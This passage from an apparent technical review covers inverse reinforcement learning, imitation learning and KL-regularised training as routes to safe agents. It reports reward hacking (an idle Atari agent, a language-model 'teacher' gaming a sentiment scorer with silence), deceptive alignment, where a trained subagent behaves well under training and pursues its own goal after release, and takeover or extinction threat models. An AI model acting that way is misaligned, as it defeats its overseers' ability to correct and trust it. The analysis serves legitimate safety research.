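Results were much weaker in a more complicated game. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, trained agents in Multi-Agent Craftax, a Minecraft-style survival game in which agents gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters to collect up to 22 achievements. Agents that could not see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements. Those that could see them averaged 14.44, or 15.44 when trained with a version of Ndousse and colleagues' added loss. CT was about −0.06 without the loss and −0.01 with it, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

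This was a weak test, because the experts averaged only 15.84. An agent that matched them exactly, whether or not they were in view, would have had a CT of only about 0.03, below the margin of error of 0.08. A better reason for doubt is that agents did not stay near each other on their own. When Ye and colleagues gave them extra reward for keeping others in view, they stayed closer but got less reward from the game itself. The researchers suspect that following others takes time away from exploring and collecting resources, and that agents trained with current methods learn too little from watching to make up for it.

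The agents did benefit from each other in another way. More than 90% of the time when an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it. The agent could use the table without learning anything from the builder's behaviour.

### Simple cues and the expert's values

All these agents had to learn through reward that watching others was useful. Keßler and colleagues instead designed the agents in their maze simulations to use an expert's behaviour from the start. Followers moved towards the expert, and bonus learners favoured its actions. Neither kind inferred the expert's goals or beliefs.

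At the end of each simulation, the researchers compared each learner's estimates of expected reward with the expert's. Except for followers without an internal map, agents that had learned from the expert had estimates closer to the expert's than those of agents that had learned alone. The match was closest near the rewards. Learners with a map also ended up with estimates of where each move led that were more like the expert's. The cues led them to the places the expert visited, and they learned about those places through their ordinary learning process.

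These estimates helped when conditions changed. After Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards, the bonus learners' scores dropped because their bonuses could now point to the wrong place. The bonus learners with a map recovered. All the social learners except the followers without a map ended with more accurate estimates of the new rewards than agents that learned alone. Changing the starting cells caused only a small dip for most social learners, though followers without a map again did badly.

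"Value" in these results means expected reward, and the expert and the learner collected the same rewards in the same maze. The simulations therefore do not show a learner adopting a concern that is missing from its own reward. The bonus could still have that effect for a while, because it raises the value estimate for whatever the expert does, even if the learner's own reward does not favour it. A robot that watched a careful person could come to prefer the detour round the vase even if its reward did not penalise breakage.

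With this method, the preference would probably not last if the robot kept learning after the person left. In the cell just before the vase, the true value of going straight on is 0.81, and the true value of turning onto the detour is about 0.66. The bonus could raise the robot's estimate for the detour above 0.81, but with nobody there to renew the bonus, each trip round the vase would pull the estimate back towards 0.66. Once the robot had also learned the value of going straight on, it would walk through the vase.

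## Can an agent infer what others value or avoid?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot infers a reward from the person's behaviour and then pursues it, so its preference for the detour could persist. If the inferred reward penalises broken vases, the robot has a reason to go round them even when nobody is there.

### Working backwards from a walk

To make this inference, the robot needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions. It could assume that people always act optimally, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as noisily rational. They usually choose better actions but may choose any:

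P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the discounted reward that follows, under the candidate reward R, if the person takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action: at 0 they act at random, and at high values they almost never slip. Multiplying these probabilities over every recorded step gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, P(D | R). Bayes' rule then combines it with how plausible the reward was beforehand:

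P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

Suppose a person stands in the cell just before the vase, and the robot is considering two rewards. Both pay 1 for reaching the door, and one of them also subtracts 1 for breaking the vase. With γ at 0.9 and β at 5, the model gives these figures:

| Next step | Q\* if breakage costs nothing | Probability | Q\* if breakage costs 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, through the vase | 0.81 | 42% | −0.19 | 0.6% |
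| Up | 0.66 | 19% | 0.66 | 39% |
| Down | 0.66 | 19% | 0.66 | 39% |
| Left | 0.66 | 19% | 0.53 | 21% |

A step up or down is about twice as likely if the person minds breaking the vase. If the robot starts with even odds and counts only this one choice, one careful walk raises the probability that people mind breaking the vase to 67%, and five careful walks raise it to 97%.

### Rewards that fit equally well

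Another candidate reward subtracts 1 whenever someone enters the middle cell, with or without a vase in it, perhaps because the floor there is cold. While the vase stands whole in that cell, this reward and the penalty on breakage predict exactly the same probabilities at every step, so no number of careful walks can distinguish them.

The two aversions lead to different behaviour in a new room with one vase directly above the middle cell and another directly below it. A robot that avoids breaking things walks straight between the vases, through the middle cell. A robot that avoids the middle cell has to cross that column somewhere else, so it breaks one of the vases.

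Skalse and Abate call this problem partial identifiability in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and note that Ng and Russell acknowledged it in the 2000 paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. The problem matters little if the robot only has to reproduce the walk, since any reward that produces the walk will do, but it matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to learn what people want and act on it in other situations.

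How much the robot can infer about people's preferences depends on the model of how they choose actions. If people always act optimally, any breakage penalty above about 0.15 produces the same detour, so the robot cannot tell a mild dislike of breakage from a strong one. People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more, because the more they mind breaking vases, the less often they do it. Given unlimited data on what people do in every state, including states with broken vases, a correct Boltzmann model recovers a reward that ranks all policies in that environment the same way as the true reward.

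Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee still holds when the starting position changes, but that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policy when the effects of actions or the discount factor change. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that watching people in several environments helps for one of these models.

### When the model of the person is wrong

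Real people are not noisily rational in the way the formula assumes. A visitor who does not notice the vase may walk into it believing the path is clear, and the robot will wrongly infer that the visitor does not mind breaking it. According to the table, walking into the vase is about 73 times as likely if breakage carries no penalty, so this one visitor outweighs the evidence from six careful ones.

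*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers people's beliefs and biases together with their preferences. This makes the model more realistic but adds ambiguity, because a few actions often fit several combinations of the three. Human judges who saw the same behaviour also offered a range of explanations.

Some errors in the assumed model of how people choose do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) show that an algorithm based on the Boltzmann model still finds a reward with the right best policies as long as people are most likely to choose the best action in each state, regardless of exactly how often they choose the others. An algorithm that assumes people always choose optimally has no such guarantee if they deviate from this in any way.

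Later results from Skalse and Abate (2024) are more worrying. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the algorithm is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions change the world, there is no guarantee that the reward it infers will be within 0.5 of the person's, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

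The discount result depends on potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For someone who discounts at γ, these additions cancel out along any route, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so behaviour stays the same. A robot that watches this person cannot tell whether the additions are there. Suppose it infers a reward that contains them, with γ at 0.9, and then plans with γ at 0.91. The additions no longer cancel, and each arrival in s′ adds an extra −0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is −100 in one corner of the room, the robot earns an extra 1 every time it steps into that corner, as much as it earns for reaching the door.

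These worst cases do not show that typical errors are this large. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out strange rewards in advance could avoid some of them, provided the true reward is still among the candidates. Learning the behavioural model from data may not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions always exist for a learner that infers the reward and the model together from a single stream of behaviour and prefers simple explanations.

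### The person as a teacher

In the approaches described so far, the person ignores the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes an opportunity to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently does not show a watching robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long. They also point out that the robot should aim for the person to have coffee, because if it simply adopted the person's reward as its own, it would try to drink the coffee itself.

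Their alternative is a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and parameters θ that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because both players gain when the robot understands θ, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

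In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, with a paperclip worth θ and a staple worth 1 − θ. She can make two items, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. An expert acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If she does this, and the robot assumes she is such an expert and initially considers every θ equally likely, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes herself but gains 3.2 on those the robot makes.

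Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour is generally not the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects its teacher to behave that way. In a navigation task, the robot learned little from the expert's route except where the highest reward was. It estimated the whole reward better from an instructive route through several good areas. A teacher in the room with the vase could do something similar by moving the vase aside and walking through the middle cell, which would show whether she objected to entering the cell or to breaking the vase.

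*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) observes that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, which requires thinking about how the robot learns. A robot that expects to be taught can also read too much into ordinary behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes behaviour literally, paired with a human who teaches, does better than a robot that expects teaching, paired with a human who does not teach.

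### What people leave behind

The robot in Alice's rooms had no walk to watch. Shah and colleagues had it consider every past that could have led to the state s₀ in which it found the room, and add up their probabilities:

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | R)

The robot looks for the reward that makes this sum largest, taking into account which rewards were plausible beforehand. It then adds this reward to the one its designers specified.

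With this method, a robot can recognise changes that people want. In one test, a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a fresh battery, and Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep it going. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and delivered the other battery. Robots that treated every change as a side effect would not deliver it unless their instructions rewarded doing so. In another test, a robot penalised for any departure from the initial state immediately broke a moving train to stop its position from changing.

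When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point in the room with the distant vase, the robot also considered walks from other places, some of which passed the vase. This time it inferred a penalty and went round the vase. Surprisingly, the robot was safer with less information, but only because it took account of walks that Alice had never made.

The gridworlds were small, and the robot knew in advance exactly how they worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces hand-written features with learned ones and trains a network to simulate backwards from an observed state. The method performed fairly well on simulated movement tasks using a small number of states, though according to the paper, observed states cannot completely replace other information about the reward.

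### Places where nobody goes

A constraint rules out a state or action regardless of its reward. A robot can infer constraints by comparing what people do with what the behavioural model predicts they would do if nothing were forbidden. If breaking the vase carried no penalty, a person in the cell before it would walk into it 42% of the time. The chance that ten people in a row would all avoid it is then only about 0.4%, so something is probably keeping them out. But if the model predicts that people visit a remote corner on only 1% of their walks, there is a 90% chance of seeing no visits in ten walks, so seeing none is almost no evidence that the corner is off limits.

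An agent can infer that people avoid something without knowing why. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is untrodden, so the robot infers that people have chosen to keep off it. They may have wanted to keep it clean, or they may have known that the floor underneath was rotten. If the paved path was shorter, they had no reason to cross the carpet. The reason matters because a robot carrying a fire extinguisher should cross a clean carpet but not a rotten floor.

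More data of the same kind separates these explanations slowly. In the vase room, a person who assigns breakage a penalty of 1 would still step into the vase about once in 175 visits to the neighbouring cell. An agent that observes a few dozen careful walks therefore cannot distinguish that penalty from an absolute ban.

### Learning from bad examples

Another approach is to show the learner the danger. Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, trained demonstrators to walk into lava in small gridworlds. The learner saw where they went but not which actions they took. It then trained on its own task with a bonus for spending its time in different places:

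J = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] + λ D_KL(d_π ‖ d_e)

The first term is the ordinary discounted reward. In the second, d_π and d_e are the shares of time that the learner and the demonstrator spend in each state. The divergence D_KL grows as the learner spends more time where the demonstrator rarely goes. The weight λ sets the size of the bonus.

Venuto and colleagues tested six gridworlds with 20 random seeds each. A version that estimated these shares by simple averaging reached 85% success sooner than ordinary PPO in five of them and later in the sixth. The gain in those five ranged from about 3% to a factor of three (304,000 frames instead of 972,000). Their maps of where the agents went also show trained learners keeping one cell further from the lava. In a 3D world where the agent had to stay on a pavement, a related bonus kept it off the road and greatly improved its success rate. Venuto and colleagues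 urge caution about this result because it may depend on the choice of seeds, and because an agent that avoids the road has much less space to search.

Someone still has to know which demonstrators are bad, and here the designers knew because they had rewarded those demonstrators for entering the lava. Distance from a bad example is also a crude guide to safe behaviour. A clumsy visitor who breaks the vase goes on to the door, so a learner that avoids everywhere the visitor went has a reason to avoid the door too. Designers have to tune λ so that the learner diverges enough to stay safe but still finishes the task.

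Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to label the dangerous moments more precisely. Inspired by how children acquire fears from their parents, they used the same pavement world, where stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty. They gave a memory network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples and penalised the agent when the resemblance to danger passed a threshold.

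Episodes could last up to 150 steps. Over five runs of 1,000 episodes, an agent without the fear signal lasted 115 steps on average. With the signal, the average was 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25, where even a loose resemblance is punished, 135 at 0.60, and 108 at 0.95. An earlier method that compared single images averaged 61 steps. Under that method the agent always received some penalty, so it did best by walking into the road, which was the quickest way to end the episode.

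None of the fearful agents learned the task. Their average reward was between 0.000 and 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. Longer episodes mostly mean that the agent stayed out of the road without reaching its goal. The "parent" was a set of scripted examples that the agent trusted completely, so the experiment does not test whether an agent can learn fear by watching another agent act.

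### Acting on an uncertain reward

If behaviour leaves several rewards possible, the robot can take all of them into account. Suppose it is 90% sure that nobody minds the vase and assigns a 10% probability to a penalty of 1. From the cell before the vase, the straight line has an average value of 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × (−0.19) = 0.71, which is higher than the detour's 0.66. But a robot that judges each route by its worst case takes the detour, because the straight line could be worth −0.19, while the detour is worth 0.66 either way. This caution would also help in the room with the distant vase.

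*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to bound a policy's performance. The goal is to find a number that the policy's true value would exceed with 95% probability, even though the agent is never told the true reward. This can be done by drawing many rewards from P(R | D), calculating what the policy would earn under each, and taking the fifth percentile. With the Boltzmann formula, however, each candidate reward requires recalculating Q\*, which took more than ten hours of training for an Atari game.

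They avoided this by using rankings of demonstrations. If R(τ) is the total reward that a candidate gives to a demonstration τ, the probability that people prefer τ_j to τ_i is

exp(β R(τ_j)) / [exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j))]

This needs only the two totals. The reward was also a weighted sum of 64 features that a network had learned beforehand, so testing a new candidate meant changing the weights. A laptop could then draw 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes.

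The bound proved useful against reward hacking:

| Policy | Average predicted return | 95% lower bound | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider: does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout: best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout: never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout: trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

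Doing nothing has a high average in Beam Rider, because longer games went with better play in the demonstrations and an idle agent survives until the emulator times out. The idle agent's low lower bound reveals the error. But in Breakout the lowest bound went to the best policy, whose play went far beyond the demonstrations, none of which scored more than 32. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked example of this policy and one of the idle policy, the best policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. A low bound may therefore mean that a policy is bad or merely unfamiliar, and a person may have to look at the policy to find out which.

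The 95% figure also assumes that the behavioural model is right and that the true reward is among the candidates. If none of the 64 features records whether a vase is broken, every sampled reward ignores breakage and the bound will be wrong despite its stated confidence level. The later work by Skalse and Abate shows how much can depend on such assumptions.

Researchers have also scaled up planning under an uncertain reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the cooperative game to building houses in a Minecraft-like world, where an assistant had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures its partner had in mind. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. PPO had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time. Most of its early blocks were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a network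 to predict rewards and the partner's next actions, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

In simulation, a model of a human builder working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero as its assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the human model used 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

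The assistant maximises expected reward, so it has no lower bound like the one Brown and colleagues calculated, and its mistakes result only in misplaced blocks. It also learned from a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best partners for training combined imitation of real players with planning, and they warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real people.

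## Is an agent that imitates safe people itself safe?

An imitator predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that, so one might expect it to be about as safe as the person. It pursues no reward, whereas an agent that infers people's rewards can infer the wrong ones and then pursue them very effectively.

### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this expectation for the worst possible accident, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, so an advanced imitator should be unlikely to act this way. Cohen and Hutter do consider long-term planning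 agents, including reinforcement learners, an extinction risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

The claim is narrow. A perfect imitation of a careless visitor still breaks the vase.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could still become dangerous. In one of these, Krueger argued in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "do this as a person would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might settle on it. The learner would then do whatever works best for a task, which could include seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all of its data, and records of human behaviour are strong evidence against this explanation because people never take over the world to make sure a job gets done. The learner could still suppose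 that people plan optimally in a few special contexts, but that is more complicated than supposing they behave like people throughout. The reply is convincing for situations that resemble the records, but in a situation without precedent, the records cannot provide evidence against either explanation.

Another argument, from Yudkowsky, is that an imitator that can predict how people plan must have some ability to plan, and a good enough planner would find that controlling people helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people takes only human-style planning, which is usually a bit lazy. A plan also does nothing until something carries it out. Part of an imitator might work out which emails and payments would get some computers built, but this only changes values in the machine's memory. The emails go out only if the imitator predicts that the person would send them.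 This seems right as long as the planning part has no goal of its own and no control over what the imitator does.

The argument from deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, does not need that condition. Training might produce a network containing a subagent, a part with its own goal, that understands it is being trained. The subagent would imitate people faithfully so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its own goal after release.

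Cohen and Hutter have two main replies. First, the subagent's choices during training affect only a prediction, so it doesn't need to model a world that lasts beyond the network's next update. Second, a network that imitates well must already contain a part that works out what a person would do. The subagent only approves that part's answer every time. A constant could do the same, so training should put the subagent's parameters to better use.

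They admit that the second reply is not decisive, because it depends on how the network is built and is harder to make if the two parts share parameters. The first reply is somewhat weaker for a system that learns from human writing, since people write about how AI systems are trained and released. Cohen and Hutter argue that modelling one's own choices as acting on the outside world adds complexity beyond knowing about that world. Their argument does not settle whether training favours the simpler model, which is an empirical question.

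### Power that nobody has had

Matthew Barnett raised a further objection in the comments on Grilo (2024), *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a forum post that shared an earlier version of the paper. Barnett pointed out that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with that much power. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they will probably not become that powerful, and thought this a poor basis for long-term safety.

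Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually and have less use for each further gain, so a good imitator would also stop well short of control. Barnett thought many people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could, and would have been surprised if the share were below 10%. Neither had evidence about how people act when they can take that much money or power.

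The objection undermines the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument more than the second. As Grilo noted, someone who seizes power usually wants other people around, if only to be praised by them. An agent that imitates such a person might become a tyrant without causing extinction, and the paper's conclusion does not rule that out. Geoffrey Miller argued in the same discussion that some extremists do want most people dead, and that someone could train an agent to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups will not train the most powerful models, but this relies on the cost of training rather than on any property of imitation.

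Barnett's point applies to the learner as well as to people. An imitator with vast power would be in situations none of its demonstrators had faced, so it would have no examples to follow. Much smaller departures from the demonstrations cause the same problem.

### How small mistakes compound

Behavioural cloning learns only from situations the demonstrator got into. Suppose everyone in the recordings passes above the vase. A clone that slips and steps down instead of up ends up in the bottom row, where it has no examples. One step right and one step up from there would take it into the vase.

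Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on this damage, which comes from earlier work by two of them. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and no step can cost more than 1. Over a task of T steps, the expected total cost J then satisfies

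J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The square arises because the clone has T chances to slip, and each slip can cause errors in up to T steps. The table shows the expected number of errors for a clone that slips once in 1,000 steps in familiar states, with and without recovery.

| Steps in the task | Errors if it recovers at once | Errors if it never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
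| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

When the clone never recovers, making the task ten times longer, from 100 steps to 1,000, produces about 75 times as many errors.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A person demonstrates the task and the clone trains on the recordings. The clone then acts, and the person marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. These new examples join the old ones, the clone trains again on all of them, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes

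J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best policy the clone could have learned, measured over all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

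DAgger helps less when mistakes are permanent. If a broken vase is penalised on every later step, u can be nearly as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The clone also has to reach bad situations during training before anyone can show it what to do in them. Having the person make some of the decisions in early rounds makes accidents rarer but does not prevent them.

### Fewer errors than expected

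Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning works better on long tasks than researchers had believed. The classical bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead studied how well a clone performs after training on n demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. This loss adds up log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded actions, so it is large when the clone gives a low probability to something the demonstrator did.

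Their proof counts whole walks instead of single steps. A clone and a demonstrator pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. The older analysis bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any disagreement during a whole walk, and find that it shrinks just as fast with more demonstrations. If R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned, then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall in reward is at most

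8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend directly on the length of the task. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 5%, a clone doing a task with a total reward of at most 1 falls short of the demonstrator by at most about 0.085, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn up to 1, R grows with the length of the task, but the bound on the shortfall then grows in proportion to the length, not its square.

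Experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider were consistent with this. The shortfall, as a share of the expert's reward, stayed level or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. But it rose in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complex policy.

The result assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, a set of possible policies that includes the demonstrator's, and a clone that uses the same parameters at every step. If the clone has separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger can help. The first two conditions rarely hold when the demonstrator is a person. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method avoids this in general. If none of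 the possible policies matches the demonstrator's, the remaining error can also grow with the task's length. The improved bound is therefore more reassuring for a clone of a consistent computer program than for a clone of a person.

### Adding reward to imitation

An imitator is not meant to outperform its demonstrators, so developers who want better performance often train it further with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover the resulting agent. A robot that first learned to imitate careful people and was then trained on the reward for reaching the door would learn to knock over the vase in its path.

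A common safeguard penalises the agent for departing from a base policy β, which is usually the original imitator. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / β(a))

The sum runs over the actions, and π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities of action a under the agent's policy and the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does.

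The person who minds breaking the vase steps into it from the neighbouring cell only 0.6% of the time and steps up 39% of the time. At that cell, a robot that always steps into the vase has a divergence from this person of about 5.2 nats, and one that always steps up has a divergence of about 0.9. Developers can subtract λ × KL(π‖β) from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before the penalty, the straight line was worth 0.81 from this cell and the detour 0.66, so counting only this one choice, any λ above about 0.04 makes the detour the better option. Developers can also cap the agent's total divergence.

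Limiting KL divergence from the base policy is useful for safety because any finite limit rules out actions the base policy never takes. Taking such an action even occasionally makes the divergence infinite. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that another common measure, total variation distance, lacks this property. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

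But the base policy is normally a learned imitation of people, and it may give some probability to actions people never take. Suppose a person never steps into the vase, but an imitator trained on limited data gives this a 1% probability. The imitation is still good, since the divergence from person to imitator is only 0.01 nats. A robot that matches the imitator exactly receives no penalty, yet it breaks the vase 1% of the time, and its divergence from the person is infinite.

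### What a Bayesian imitator leaves possible

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how far an agent can exploit this gap when it learns from a Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers many accounts of how people choose and weights each by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted their actions. Its policy is the weighted average. In the ideal version they study, the accounts include every policy a computer program could produce, and a program of L bits starts with weight 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight.

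Suppose this imitator has watched careful people in the room with the vase for years, and there has never been a power cut. One account is that people are always careful. Another is that they are careful until the first power cut and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both predict every recorded step equally well, so the imitator cannot tell from the recordings which is right. The second account needs a program that is Δ bits longer, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ. Every other account has a similar variant that changes at the first power cut. When that power cut comes, these variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

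An agent that is penalised for departing from this imitator can therefore behave well until the power cut and then act as the twins do. Because the imitator gives that behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), the agent's total divergence from then on is at most Δ bits, or about 0.7Δ nats, however long it continues. The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the agent's utility function, which here adds up its rewards, and E is the unprecedented event. The product vξ multiplies the value the agent is aiming for by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for finding a policy that reaches this value. Nothing in the formula depends on how safe the demonstrators were.

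More demonstrations hardly help, because as they accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem does not rule out a sufficiently strict budget. Even compact code for such a search would probably take hundreds of bits or more. But the budget has to cover the agent's whole life, and even 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10,000 nats over a million steps, which could well be enough for the switch.

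Krueger's worry about optimal planning also applies here, in a milder form. An imitator acting alone might follow the twins with only a tiny probability, so Cohen and Hutter's reply can still hold for pure imitation. But reinforcement learning makes such behaviour much more likely wherever it earns more reward. The danger also requires a flawed reward, so that nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour, and an agent capable enough to find that behaviour.

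### The silent teacher

No computer can run the ideal imitator in full, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), and the agent had a total limit of 10 or 20 nats on its divergence from the original model.

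The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so repeated silence earned a steady reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode.

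A divergence of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on behaviour that the base model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to imitate.

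They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With the same total budget, silences were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agents, and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per token was lower. This supports the advice to limit total divergence and not just the divergence per token.

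The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. It also did not test one step of the theory. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward, whereas silence is simple in its own right and happened to earn a high reward under this scoring. The experiment does show that a reward can push a model far from human behaviour through actions that are only mildly improbable under the model.

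### An imitator that asks for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This pessimistic imitator also weighs many accounts of the person, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading accounts assigns to it, rather than an average. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

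Suppose three accounts remain of a person standing in the cell before the vase:

| | Up | Down | Right, through the vase | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Account B | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Account C | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Equal average | 57% | 40% | 3% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

The imitator that averages the three accounts breaks the vase 3% of the time because one account allows it. The pessimistic imitator could break it only if all three accounts allowed it.

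An account stays in the leading group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every account ranked above it. If the true account of the person starts with weight w, it stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would.

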